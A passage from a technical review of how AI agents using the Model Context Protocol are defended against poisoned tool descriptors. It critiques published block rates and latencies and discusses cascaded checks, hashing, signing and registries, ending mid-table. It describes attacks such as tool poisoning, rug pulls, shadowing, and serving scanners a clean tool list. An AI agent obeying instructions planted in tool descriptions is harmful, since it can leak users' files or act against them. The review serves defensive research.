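The most puzzling result is that signing stopped 10% of the attacks that otherwise got through. The signature check should pass every poisoned tool that its publisher has signed and reject every malicious descriptor substituted for a signed one. The researchers describe poisoning in one place as replacing a harmless descriptor, which would explain a block rate near 100%, but nothing in the design explains the 10%.

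*SMSR* (2026) studied attacks on agents' stored memories. As one would expect, its signature check reduced the success rate of every unsigned attack to zero but let through malicious entries that carried valid signatures. The unsigned attacks included one whose fluent wording had completely defeated a heuristic filter. A second defence, which compared several answers, had to deal with the signed entries.

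Jamshidi and colleagues don't explain the gain from signing, which has at least two possible causes. A tenth of the relevant trials may have contained descriptors with missing or invalid signatures, or the gain may be random variation between runs. The first version's table gives neither the number of trials in each row nor a margin of error. If each row had 200 trials, for example, a difference of nearly 10 percentage points between two rows could be due to chance. The gain from signing would then be well within that range, the gain from rules would be borderline and the gain from vetting would be clearly outside it.

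By the same calculation, the stack's 8.6-point advantage over vetting alone would be slightly too small to be sure of. Distinguishing the two would take about 225 trials per row. The paper's total number of trials is also unclear. The first version mentions more than 1,800 runs, but its counts for the prompting styles imply 4,000, and one of its analyses of delay uses 500.

The 0.24-second delay from signing is also hard to explain. It is roughly 2,000 times as long as an Ed25519 verification, and RSA is fast too. The difference could come from a network request, though the paper doesn't describe one, or from random variation. GPT-4's response times had a standard deviation of 3.05 seconds, so with 200 trials per row, two averages could differ by about 0.6 seconds by chance.

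Jamshidi and colleagues propose combining these two uncertain figures into a measure of "defence utility", the gain in block rate divided by the added delay. The full stack scores about 19 percentage points per second. Signing would be the best single defence, at 24 points per second, ahead of vetting at 22 and rules at 16. The ranking could therefore lead a buyer to choose signing, even though it has the least evidence behind it.

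The separate delays add up to 1.92 seconds, but the full stack added only 1.62 seconds. Both figures could be right, because a stack can run checks at the same time or stop after the first one that blocks a call. The random variation is large enough that it's hard to tell whether the stack really saved time.

### Figures that disagree

The revised version reports two false-positive rates for vetting, 28.2% in one table and 18.8% in another. The tables may use different sets of harmless tools, but the researchers don't say so. If the full stack was tested on the same tools as vetting and any layer can block a call, the stack can't wrongly block fewer calls than vetting alone, so only the lower figure fits the stack's rate of 21.6%. The estimate of 25.7%, which assumes that the layers' false alarms are independent, also depends on the lower figure.

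Task success adds no further evidence, because in every configuration it equals exactly 100% minus the false-positive rate. Real agents also fail harmless tasks for other reasons, such as choosing the wrong tool or misreading its output, so the exact match suggests that the researchers calculated one figure from the other or defined success as not being blocked. The fall in task success from 93.5% to 78.4% is therefore the same finding as the rise in false positives.

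The results for GPT-4 without added defences are also inconsistent. In the comparison of defences, it blocked 41.2% of poisoning attacks and took 4.83 seconds, but other tables in the first version give 60.1% and 2.35 seconds. The trials may have used different prompts or settings, but 60.1% is nearly as high as the rate with vetting. In the email case study, the full stack took between 2.9 and 4.7 seconds, less than the 4.83 seconds for the supposedly undefended model in the main comparison. Comparisons within one table are therefore more meaningful than comparisons between tables.

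There is a similar discrepancy in another evaluation, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş describe. It tested three security settings on 15 MCP servers. The abstract reports a reduction in successful attacks of up to 94%, but the corresponding table lists average reductions of 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3%. The words "up to" may make the 94% figure technically correct, but it gives a much more favourable impression than the averages do.

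### What changed in the revision

The revised version calls the first model GPT-5.3 instead of GPT-4, but its block rates and latencies are the same to the last decimal place, which would be very unlikely for two different models. The first version may have used the wrong name, or the revision may have changed the name without new trials. The researchers don't explain which, so the results shouldn't be used as evidence about either model.

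The name "LLaMA-3.5", which appears in both versions, is doubtful because Meta never released a Llama 3.5. It released Llama 3.3 in December 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. The researchers may have meant another Llama 3 model or a modified version of one. Other researchers can't repeat the test without the model's exact name.

A table in the first version lists false-positive rates of 91.3–97.3% and describes nearly all harmless calls as blocked, while the revised version gives rates of 3–10%. The first version's formula subtracts the block rate for harmless tools from 100%, which gives the share of harmless calls that the system *allowed*. Elsewhere, the first version reports block rates of 3–10% for harmless tools and calls this minimal. The lower rates in the revision therefore seem to reflect a corrected formula rather than less restrictive models.

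This correction makes the paper's false-alarm figures more believable, but it doesn't resolve the discrepancy between the two rates for vetting or the question of the model names. Anyone citing the first version's 91–97% is probably repeating an error.

### The conclusions that survive

Vetting probably stops more poisoned descriptors than simple rules do. It had the largest gain in the experiment, which makes sense because a language model can recognise a harmful request that contains none of the phrases in a rule. The added delay of about one second is also plausible, because the client has to wait for another model to answer.

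The finding that the defences work better together than alone is also reasonable, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even if the 72.2% block rate is exact, more than a quarter of the attacks got through, so a company that installs all three defences still needs to limit what the agent can do.

Signing came last in the table, with 47.0%, but the comparison covered only tool poisoning. It didn't test unauthorised changes to approved descriptors, which signatures are good at detecting, so the result is no basis for deciding whether to sign manifests.

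The models' resistance to more determined attackers is harder to judge. A stress test used an automated search to find prompts that made a malicious tool more attractive, with up to 50 attempts for each task and model. GPT-4's block rate for poisoning fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, DeepSeek's from 49.3% to 37.0% and LLaMA-3.5's from 42.0% to 30.1%. But the search changed the end of the user's request, and an attacker who controls only a tool descriptor can't do that. The test therefore shows that a favourable prompt can weaken resistance, but it doesn't measure how well an attacker could do by rewriting the descriptor.

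Shaikh and Montaruli likewise recommend several layers, including pinned hashes, signed definitions and scans when a tool is registered. They tested only the scans, so their work supports the case for more than one check but doesn't confirm the 72.2%.

### MCPSecBench and two other defences

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison of signing, rules and vetting. The nearest substitute is *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 17 types of attack on MCP systems. Its February 2026 version tested Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's interface with GPT-4.1, and the coding agent Cursor. It ran each attack 15 times on each host it applied to, and a language model judged whether the attack had succeeded.

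They then added two existing defences, one at a time, and repeated 11 of the attacks. MCIP-Guardian was designed for MCP and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks (FAN) for language-model agents more generally, and both work while the agent is running. The researchers left out signatures and static scanners, so the study can test only the broader claim that current defences stop some attacks but miss many.

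Averaged over the three hosts, the attack success rates for the three main descriptor attacks were:

| Attack | No added defence | With MCIP-Guardian | With FAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 100% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Rug pull | 86.7% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Shadowing | 26.7% | 37.8% | 6.7% |

MCIP-Guardian stopped two of 45 poisoning attacks, both on OpenAI's interface, and FAN stopped none. Even allowing for the small sample, MCIP-Guardian's true rate is unlikely to be much above 15%. Jamshidi and colleagues' vetting stopped 38% of the poisoning attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The two experiments used different defences and attacks, so both results can be right, but the gap between them is a good reason not to expect 38% from every product that uses a second model.

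The increase in successful shadowing attacks with MCIP-Guardian may be due to chance. It came entirely from OpenAI's interface, where successes rose from 8 to 13 out of 15. In this test, shadowing has a narrower meaning: a malicious description gets the agent to call a second tool that alters a trusted tool's output. Cursor's low rate without a defence was partly accidental, because Cursor restricts repeated tool calls within a turn.

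In their summary figures, Yang and colleagues report that MCIP-Guardian mitigated 17.9% of the attacks on average and FAN 28.9%. For rug pulls, they credit MCIP-Guardian with only 4.4%, even though attack success fell by 26.7 percentage points. The gap may arise because they attribute part of the increase in refusals to the main model becoming better at recognising attacks. A buyer comparing products should therefore ask whether "blocked" attacks are those the product stopped or all those that failed.

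Despite these differences, tool poisoning was the hardest attack to stop in both experiments, followed by rug pulls and then shadowing. Jamshidi and colleagues' three models blocked 42–60% of tool poisoning, 59–73% of rug pulls and 75–97% of shadowing attacks. Yang and colleagues found the same order without added defences, and their two defences reduced tool poisoning the least. This shared order is more useful than either set of exact percentages, although it is less certain for shadowing, which the two teams defined differently.

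Both studies also found large differences between systems. With MCIP-Guardian, the rug pull never succeeded on Claude Desktop but succeeded in every trial on Cursor. An organisation may therefore need to test a defence separately on each host it uses.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the defences cost to run, but not how often they blocked harmless calls. MCIP-Guardian raised the average cost of a round of testing from $0.41 to $0.76 on Claude Desktop, from $0.11 to $0.18 on OpenAI's interface and from $0.11 to $0.46 on Cursor. FAN cost about as much as running without a defence. Jamshidi and colleagues' table of delays omits this expense, which could matter more than an extra second to a company whose agents make millions of calls.

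*ShieldNet* (2026) also supports the general trade-off between fixed rules and language models. It tested ways to detect malicious tools whose descriptions and inputs looked normal. Static MCP scanners performed very poorly. Large language models that examined the tools' network traffic detected more of the attacks, but they raised many false alarms and were too slow to use in real time. Because the attacks were hidden in the tools' behaviour, the test provides little evidence about poisoned descriptions. It does suggest that language models tend to have the same two drawbacks when they improve detection as vetting had in Montréal.

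## In what order should the checks run, and how much delay do they add?

With all three defences on, each request in the Montréal experiment took 1.62 seconds longer. A client can avoid most of that delay by reusing the result of each descriptor check and running only the checks on call details every time. Fast checks should generally run before slow ones, but the time this saves depends on whether a fast check is allowed to accept a tool or only reject one.

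### Series and cascade

When checks run in series, a tool has to pass every one. An attack gets through only if all the checks miss it, but false alarms accumulate. Three checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless tools will together flag 14.3% of them if their errors are independent.

In a cascade, a fast check decides the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a slower check. This saves time and money, but later checks can't correct anything the fast check wrongly accepts. If a classifier accepts 5% of malicious descriptors as clearly harmless, those descriptors never reach the language model behind it, and the system can't catch more than 95% of attacks however good that model is. An attacker who knows this can concentrate on getting past the classifier.

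The expected delay of a cascade with three checks is

$$E[T] = t_1 + p_1 t_2 + p_1 p_2 t_3$$

where $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ are the times of the checks, $p_1$ is the share of texts that the first check passes on, and $p_2$ is the share of those that the second check passes on. Suppose that fixed rules take 2 milliseconds and pass on 90% of texts, a classifier takes 50 milliseconds and passes on 10% of what it receives, and a language model takes 1,000 milliseconds. Then

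$$E[T] = 2 + 0.9 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 137 \text{ ms}$$

If all three checks always ran, every text would take 1,052 milliseconds, nearly eight times the average of 137. Only 9% of texts reach the language model, but its check accounts for 90 of those 137 milliseconds, so the average depends most on the share of texts the classifier marks as doubtful. If that share doubled from 10% to 20% of the texts the classifier checks, the average would rise to 227 milliseconds.

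No single text takes 137 milliseconds, though. In this example 10% of texts finish in 2 milliseconds, 81% in 52 and 9% in 1,052.

The order of checks in a series doesn't change which tools get through, but it can change the delay if the client stops at the first failure. Take two checks, A and B, that pass shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the tools independently of each other. Running A first is faster when

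$$t_A + p_A t_B < t_B + p_B t_A, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{t_A}{1-p_A} < \frac{t_B}{1-p_B}$$

In other words, the client should start with the check that takes the least time per rejection. In practice this saves very little, because nearly all tools are presumably harmless and a harmless tool normally has to go through every check in the series. To save time on harmless tools, the client has to let some check accept them early, and only some checks are suited to that:

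| Check | Rejecting a tool on its own | Accepting a tool on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the hash of a reviewed text | No, because most changes are harmless | Yes, if the earlier review was sound |
| Publisher's signature | Yes, if the client requires signatures | No, because a publisher can sign a malicious text |
| Fixed rules | Yes, for patterns that harmless tools rarely contain | No, because many attacks match no rule |
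| Trained classifier | Only at a strict threshold | Only at a strict threshold, and with some risk |
| Language model | Yes, if false alarms are rare enough | With some risk |

A sensible order for checking a new descriptor is therefore the hash comparison, the signature check, the rules, and then the classifier or language model, with a person deciding any cases still in doubt. Running the language model late also helps because a malicious descriptor can manipulate it, and the earlier checks reduce how many such descriptors reach it.

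### What MCP-Guard's language model added

MCP-Guard, by Xing and colleagues, is the best-documented cascade for MCP. Texts that match none of its fixed rules go to a classifier, which gives each one a score, the estimated probability that it is malicious. The researchers built the classifier on E5, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. In the revised design, only texts that score between 0.45 and 0.55 go on to a language model, which labels them "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". If the label is "unsure", the system uses the classifier's score.

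The researchers also assembled a benchmark of 70,448 attack texts, but 68,172 of them are jailbreak instructions, which try to make a model abandon its safety rules. These have little to do with tool descriptors. For their main test, the researchers used a more balanced set of 2,153 attacks and 3,105 harmless tool descriptions. They trained the classifier on 80% of it and kept 20% for evaluation. The published percentages fit a test of 432 attacks and 621 harmless descriptions, which gives these counts:

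| Configuration | Accuracy | Attacks missed | False alarms | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 74.6% | 264 | 4 | 1.8 ms |
| Classifier | 96.0% | 28 | 14 | 55.1 ms |
| Rules and classifier | 95.9% | 26 | 17 | 49.1 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.4% | 13 | 36 | 788.4 ms |
| All three, with GPT-4o-mini | 96.0% | 2 | 40 | 505.9 ms |
| All three, with Llama 3 (8B) | 96.1% | 5 | 36 | 91.5 ms |

The classifier alone and the full system with GPT-4o-mini are equally accurate, with 42 mistakes each, but the classifier mostly missed attacks while the full system mostly raised false alarms. The full system is also nine times slower. Comparing the two only by accuracy would show the same result for both and hide the difference in their mistakes.

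Xing and colleagues tried eight language models as the final check. All eight reduced missed attacks but increased false positives, as expected when a check is added in series. The researchers nevertheless claimed in the abstract of their first version that the language model minimised false positives. They dropped that claim from the abstract published in the proceedings of the ACL 2026 conference in July.

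Whether the language model is worth adding depends on how common attacks are. In the test, 41% of the texts were malicious. If only 5 of 1,000 tools were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, the rules and classifier would catch 4.7 attacks on average and raise 27 false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini added, the system would catch nearly all 5 but raise 64 false alarms. An organisation with someone to check the alarms might accept this, but an individual user probably wouldn't.

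The timings allow a test of the delay formula. The rules rejected 172 of the 1,053 texts and passed on 83.7%, so the predicted time for rules and classifier is

$$1.79 + 0.837 \times 55.06 \approx 47.9 \text{ ms}$$

which is close to the measured 49.1. Putting the rules first therefore saved about 6 milliseconds, but only because the test contained so many attacks for them to reject. The rules passed on 617 of the 621 harmless descriptions. On harmless tools alone, the formula predicts 56.5 milliseconds, slightly more than the classifier takes without the rules.

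The time for the full system is harder to explain. GPT-4o-mini raised the average from 49.1 to 505.9 milliseconds. Each review took 788.4 milliseconds, so about 58% of the texts reached the model. A classifier that is right 96% of the time is unlikely to give more than half of all texts scores between 0.45 and 0.55. The rules and classifier together judged 60% of the texts harmless, so the test may have sent nearly all of those to the language model. But the same calculation gives 58% with DeepSeek and only 25% with Llama 3, so the timings don't establish which texts were sent.

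This uncertainty affects how long ordinary tools take to load. If the language model reviews only doubtful texts, they will usually load in about 55 milliseconds. If it reviews everything the classifier labels harmless, they will take about 820 milliseconds on average. That is slightly longer than with the language model alone, so the reported average speed-up of 2.04 times over language models alone would disappear in normal use.

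MCP-Guard's classifier also had an advantage because its training and test texts came from the same collection. Before this training, E5 was only 65.4% accurate. The researchers therefore ran the full system on three outside benchmarks, where the version with Llama 3 caught between 90% and 97.5% of attacks. This is good evidence that the system can recognise attacks from other collections, but it is weak evidence about false alarms, because the results for two of the benchmarks are only possible if every text in them was an attack.

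### Other layered systems from 2026

*Securing the Tool Layer* (Yergattikar, 2026) reports on a faster system that checks both the structure and the meaning of tool traffic. It reduced the success rate of tool poisoning from 74% to under 9%, stopping nearly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The full stack in Montréal stopped about half, although the attacks and models were different. Yergattikar's system added a median of less than 120 milliseconds per call. GPT-4o-mini took more than six times as long for a single text in the tests of MCP-Guard, so most calls in Yergattikar's system probably didn't wait for a large language model.

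A layered system can also be too cautious to save time. In the audit by Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, CASCADE never acted on its language model's "harmless" verdicts, so each review took 2.5 seconds without clearing anything from the queue.

Speed matters less for scanners that examine a server before anyone installs it. *FlowGuard* (2026) reports that its scanner is up to 2.23 times faster than existing dynamic scanners, which run a server to see what it does. That would save a lot of computing time for a registry that scans thousands of servers, but users connecting to one of those servers would notice no difference.

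### Where should each check sit?

A descriptor check has to finish before the host places the text in the model's context, but it can run much earlier. *MCP-DPT* proposes placing the primary defence at the earliest boundary where someone has both the information and the authority to stop an attack, with a secondary defence further along to limit the damage if the primary one fails. The possible places are the model provider, the host, the client, the server, the network, and the registry or supply chain through which users find and install servers.

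By this rule, the primary defence against tool poisoning belongs in the registry, which can read a descriptor before any client downloads it. This is also more efficient, because a registry can do a slow review once for thousands of users. But many users install servers directly from a website or code repository, so their descriptors never pass through a registry.

A registry is also badly placed to stop a tool that becomes malicious later. *MCP-DPT* uses a rug pull to explain why one check isn't enough. When someone submits the tool, the registry has only its description and declared interface to check, and both look harmless. The tool changes its behaviour after approval, when only the host can detect the change. The host therefore needs its own check, even for tools from a careful registry.

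The same study compares 49 kinds of attack with 13 defences and finds that most of the protection is concentrated on tools. Eleven of the defences cover tool poisoning, but only one covers an attacker who intercepts messages on the network. A defence counts as covering an attack if it is in a position to stop it, even if it does so unreliably. MCIP-Guardian, for example, counts as covering tool poisoning, though it stopped only two of 45 such attacks in tests by Yang and colleagues. The comparison is therefore useful for finding places that have no defence, but not for choosing between defences.

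Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, put most of their checks at the moment of the call. Their proposed architecture shares the name MCPShield with the language-model scanner discussed earlier but is a separate project. Before each call, it would check four things:

1. The agent holds a permission for this tool and these inputs, and the permission hasn't expired. A further policy can forbid calling one tool after another.
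2. The tool's signature is valid, its definition still has the approved hash, and its version number hasn't gone backwards.
3. No input contains data that the receiving server isn't cleared to see. To make this possible, the system labels all data with the server it came from.
4. The sequence of calls follows the operator's rules, such as a limit on the number of calls or a requirement to ask the user before a risky action.

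Acharya and Gupta estimate that the four checks would take 4–9 milliseconds per call. Over 500 calls, that adds at most 4.5 seconds, far less than the main model's own processing time. But they calculated this by adding up published figures for similar components, without building the system. The estimate also leaves out a language-model reviewer. Its figure for checking the operator's rules is based on the speed of MCP-Guard's pattern rules, which missed 264 of 432 attacks.

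The claim that the architecture covers 91% of threats needs similar caution. The figure counts the types of attack that at least one of the four checks addresses, which is 21 of 23, including malicious instructions in descriptions. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that it is theoretical. The best single defence in their comparison covers 34%, which supports combining several checks, but neither figure measures how many attacks a working system would stop.

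Checking a tool's hash only when the agent calls it leaves a gap, because shadowing works without a call to the malicious tool. Acharya and Gupta's formal requirement for tool integrity applies only to tools that the agent calls, so it would still be met if a server changed an uncalled tool's descriptor after approval. Their recommendation for future versions of MCP is better here, because clients would verify every definition before the model sees it. The natural time to compare hashes is therefore whenever the client receives a new tool list, and the comparison should cover every tool on it. Repeating the comparison at each call adds little if the client's copy hasn't changed.

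InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, an engineer's account of building a platform for AI agents, follows nearly the same principle as MCP-DPT. It recommends that a gateway, a program through which all MCP traffic passes, store a hash of each server's tool list at registration and compare it after every reconnection or update. The article rates the burden of this control as high because legitimate upgrades need new approval. Its suggested rollout therefore puts this control in the fourth week, after password protection for development tools, safer tool code and limits on outgoing connections.

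To reduce the work, the gateway automatically approves cosmetic changes and holds material ones for a person. This is a cascade with early acceptance, so a material change mistaken for a cosmetic one skips human review. A program can't easily tell which edits to a description are cosmetic, because one extra word can change what an instruction means. In the article's sample code, an automatically approved text also becomes the new baseline, so several small changes could add up to a large one that no person has seen. Comparing each new version with the last text that a person approved would fix this.

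### When the user pays for the delay

Suppose an agent has 40 tools and a language model needs one second for each review. If the client reviews all the descriptors one at a time when the user connects the tools, the user waits 40 seconds once, which averages 0.08 seconds per call over 500 calls. If the client instead reviews each call, the user waits one second every time, or more than eight minutes over the same 500 calls. Descriptor review adds less total delay once the agent has made more than 40 calls.

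The delay can fall at three moments:

| Moment | Useful checks | Delay in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The user connects the tools | Signature, descriptor rules, review of every descriptor | 40 s, mostly for the review |
| A descriptor changes | The same checks on the new text | 1 s for each changed tool |
| The agent proposes a call | Allowlist, limits on inputs and destinations, review of the call | A few milliseconds for the rules, 1 s for the review |

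Descriptor updates rarely change the comparison much. Even if all 40 descriptors changed every 500 calls, the average delay would still be 0.08 seconds per call. A server that changes its descriptors every few minutes would add far more delay, but such frequent changes would justify a closer look at the server anyway.

Call review can still be worth a one-second delay, because it can compare a request with what the user asked for, which descriptor review can't do. A reasonable compromise is to review every descriptor once, but review only those calls that could do serious harm, such as sending data or deleting files. If one call in ten is in this group, call review adds an average of 0.1 seconds per call, and both reviews together add 0.18 seconds. The rule that selects the risky calls then becomes the first check in a cascade, so any harmful call it misses goes ahead without review.

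### Reusing a verdict

If the client stores each verdict with the descriptor's hash, it only has to look up the hashes when the server sends its tool list again, which takes almost no time. Each tool needs its own hash. With one hash for the whole list, the client couldn't tell which tool had changed and might have to review all 40 because of one edit.

A matching descriptor hash isn't always enough to reuse an old verdict, because the verdict also depends on the language model that produced it, the instructions that model received and the version of the rules. If any of these change, the client should treat the verdict as out of date. Otherwise a better reviewer will never examine the tools that an older one accepted.

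For a joint review of all the descriptors, the client also needs a hash of the whole set, because adding a tool creates a new combination without changing the existing hashes.

Storing verdicts also makes mistakes last longer. If a malicious descriptor passes once by luck, the client will keep accepting it until the text changes. The client can reduce this risk by repeating old reviews in the background.

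An organisation can share the stored verdicts among its staff. If 200 people use the same 40 tools, reviewing the tools separately for each person takes 8,000 seconds of computing time, while reviewing them once for everyone takes 40 seconds. But one wrong verdict then affects everyone, and anyone who can edit the shared list can mark a malicious tool as safe, so the list needs strict access control and ideally its own signature.

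Call reviews are much harder to reuse because the inputs usually differ between calls, and even an identical call may be right for one task and harmful in another. Sending a report to a colleague is fine when the user has asked for it, but a stored approval shouldn't let the agent send it again when the instruction comes from a descriptor.

### Parallel reviews and slow outliers

The client can also shorten the 40-second wait by running the reviews at the same time. The total delay then equals that of the slowest review, so the average review time becomes less important than the occasional slow one. If each of 40 reviews has a 1% chance of taking 10 seconds, the chance that at least one does is

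$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

In the test of CASCADE, 5% of Llama 3's reviews took more than 4.3 seconds. If 40 such reviews ran in parallel at the same speed, the user would wait longer than 4.3 seconds about 87% of the time. Running them one after another would take about 100 seconds at the average speed. But a laptop probably can't run 40 reviews at once without slowing each one, and providers of online models often limit simultaneous requests.

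When tools are reviewed in parallel, a cascade reduces cost more than waiting time. In the example with an average of 137 milliseconds, each text has a 9% chance of reaching the language model. With 40 tools, at least one text will reach it 98% of the time, and the user will then wait about a second, almost as long as if the language model had reviewed them all. The cascade still cuts the number of language-model reviews from 40 to about four.

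Small classifiers have fewer slow outliers. The docs.rs documentation for *jailguard 0.1.2*, a free detector of malicious instructions, gives a median check time of about 14 milliseconds on a recent Apple processor, with 99% of checks finishing within about 19. The developer reported these figures. The detector also takes about 140 milliseconds to start, so a client should keep it running rather than reload it for each tool.

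A median is a poor measure of the worst delays. The median of under 120 milliseconds that Yergattikar reports would be the same even if one call in a hundred took 10 seconds. An agent that makes 50 calls in a task would then have a 39% chance of at least one such delay. Buyers should also ask for the 95th or 99th percentile, the time within which 95% or 99% of checks finish.

The client also needs a rule for reviews that don't finish in time. If the client accepts the tool anyway, an attacker can try to bypass the check by slowing the review. If it blocks everything until the review finishes, one slow review stops the agent from working. The better rule is to hold back only the unreviewed tool and let the agent start with the others.

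### Why a single risk score can favour no defence

Some delay will remain, and the operator has to decide how much safety is worth it. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, the first version of the Montréal paper, propose a single score that combines the two:

$$R = \alpha P + \beta L$$

Here $P$ is the share of attacks that succeed and $L$ is the average response time in seconds. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ express how much each of them matters, and a lower score is better. The following table applies the formula to the experiment's results for GPT-4, with $\beta$ set to 1 and three values of $\alpha$:

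| Defence | $P$ | $L$ | $R$ with $\alpha = 1$ | $R$ with $\alpha = 5.5$ | $R$ with $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 4.83 s | **5.42** | 8.06 | 10.71 |
| Signed manifest | 0.530 | 5.07 s | 5.60 | 7.99 | 10.37 |
| Static guardrail | 0.485 | 5.47 s | 5.96 | 8.14 | 10.32 |
| LLM vetting | 0.364 | 5.87 s | 6.23 | **7.87** | 9.51 |
| All three | 0.278 | 6.45 s | 6.73 | 7.98 | **9.23** |

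For the same measurements, the best choice depends on the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With equal weights, having no defence is best. Signing alone is best when $\alpha$ is between about 4.1 and 4.8 times $\beta$, vetting alone is best between about 4.8 and 6.7 times, and the full stack is best above that. Fixed rules alone are never the best choice.

Equal weights can make speed count for more than safety, because $P$ can never exceed 1 while $L$ has no upper limit. In the same paper, response times ranged from 0.65 seconds for LLaMA-3.5 to 16.97 seconds for DeepSeek. With equal weights, that gap of more than 16 seconds outweighs any possible difference in safety, so a fast model that fell for every attack would score better than a slow one that fell for none. Measuring the time in milliseconds would distort the score even more, unless the user also divided $\beta$ by 1,000.

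The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ is the number of seconds of delay that the user would accept to prevent one successful attack. But $P$ comes from trials in which every request involved an attack, while the delay affects all requests. If only one request in 1,000 involves an attack, the full stack prevents 0.31 successful attacks per 1,000 requests and adds 1,620 seconds of waiting. That is about 5,200 seconds, or nearly an hour and a half, for each attack prevented. This much delay is reasonable for keeping a company's customer database secret, but excessive for an agent that can only look up the weather.

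The score also leaves out false positives, so a filter that blocked every tool within a millisecond would get an excellent score. An operator can avoid this by setting a maximum false-positive rate and a maximum delay, then choosing the defence that stops the most attacks within those limits.

Changing when a check runs can matter more than adjusting the weights. In the table, vetting adds 1.04 seconds to each request. If the client could get the same protection by reviewing 40 descriptors once, and the delay were spread over 500 calls, vetting would add only 0.08 seconds per call. Vetting would then be better than no defence whenever $\alpha$ was more than about 0.36 times $\beta$, which includes the case of equal weights.

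## What do agent products, registries and scanners check today?

The current MCP specification doesn't require anyone to sign, scan or pin a tool descriptor, so each product's developers decide what to check. Most of the clients that researchers have tested check very little before a descriptor reaches the model. The official registry can't make up for this, because it doesn't store descriptors. Separate tools offer pinning and scanning, but users have to find and install them.

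### What the specification requires

The July 2026 version of the specification uses "must" for binding rules and "should" for rules that a developer can set aside for a good reason. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page that covers descriptors, most of the protections are only recommendations:

| Subject | Rule | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's annotations | The client distrusts them unless it trusts the server | Must |
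| The tools that the model can use | The application makes them clear to the user | Should |
| The inputs of a proposed call | The client shows them to the user first | Should |
| A changed tool list | The server notifies clients that have subscribed | Should |
| A descriptor's signature, hash or version number | None, and the format has no field for them | – |

It isn't clear whether the rule on annotations extends to the main description. The overview of the previous version, by the Model Context Protocol (2025) project, recommends distrusting "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations", which could mean all descriptive text or only the optional hints. The overview also says that the protocol can't enforce its security principles. Even for annotations, each client decides how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server, according to a March post on the Model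 Context Protocol blog.

The specification requires clients to reject tool descriptors with certain formatting errors. A server can ask a client to copy a tool's input into an HTTP request header. If the header's name breaks the formatting rules, a client that connects over HTTP must drop that tool and keep the others. A client could handle a tool with a suspicious description in the same way, but the specification doesn't require this.

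Change notices are little help against a rug pull, because an attacker can choose not to send one. A client will still see the new text when it next fetches the tool list, but in the specification's example it can keep its cached copy for five minutes before fetching again.

The protocol also forbids a server from giving different tool lists to different connections, although the list may change over time and may depend on the user's credentials. A server that follows this rule will send a scanner the same descriptors it sends to a user with the same permissions. A malicious server can break the rule and send the scanner a clean version, and nothing in the protocol would reveal this. A clean scan from someone else's computer is therefore weaker evidence than a check on the text the client received.

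### Signing proposals outside the specification

The draft change list for the July version, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, contains nine major and twelve minor changes, and none of them concerns signed descriptors. Developers outside the project have published several designs. Besides ETDI and CTMS, there are at least two from 2026:

- *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) adds a field for an Ed25519 signature to each tool definition. A client can verify it offline with a key from a policy file, and an organisation can require signatures on all its tools.
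- Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes an envelope around ordinary MCP messages. It would sign every message as well as the tool definitions and would stop an attacker from replaying old messages.

MCPS is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Sharif revised it on 21 August 2026, and it expires on 22 February 2027 unless he renews it. Its "Standards Track" label reflects Sharif's hope that it will become a standard and doesn't mean that the task force has adopted it.

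A signing scheme would probably have to become part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) before many clients supported it. There are four competing formats, and a publisher who signs in one gains nothing from a client that verifies another. Major changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). The MCP maintainers plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027 and normally want proposals finished two and a half months before a release, which in this case means mid-January. A proposal that missed that date would have to wait for a later release, the next of which is due in September 2027.

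### What the official registry records

The official MCP registry is a public directory that clients use to find servers. When it opened in September 2025, it required publishers to control the GitHub account or web domain that matched their server's name. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but it doesn't show whether the publisher is honest.

The registry holds no tool definitions because its format has no place for them. *Same Name, Different Server* examined all 72,606 version records in August 2026 and found none. A record holds a short description of the server, the packages to install and the addresses of any remote servers. The registry could therefore confirm who published a weather server, but not what description of `get_weather` the model receives.

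Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. The census assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The census recommends that the registry store each version of the tool definitions and that clients ask for consent again when the host changes. This would interrupt users far less often than asking whenever a description changes, since descriptions changed on 3,242 of the same servers.

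A "scanned" label based on registry data can be misleading. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a scanner that uses a language model to judge each server's registry description. The registry limits that description to 100 characters, and the agent doesn't read it. Bharti acknowledges that a favourable verdict is therefore no evidence about tool poisoning.

Bharti's scanner also shows how easily a hash comparison can report a false change. The program that stored the hashes removed surrounding spaces from the text before hashing it. When Bharti later hashed the raw text, 34 of 781 verdicts appeared out of date although nothing had changed. A shared canonical form solves this problem for signatures, and operators who pin descriptors need one too.

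### How clients handle a new descriptor

In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven clients with four poisoned tools. The tools tried to make the agent read private files, record the user's other tool calls, create a deceptive link or run a downloaded script. The researchers rated each result safe, partly safe or unsafe:

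| Client | Checks descriptors with fixed rules | Shows the inputs of a call | Attacks rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | No | Partly | 3 of 4 |
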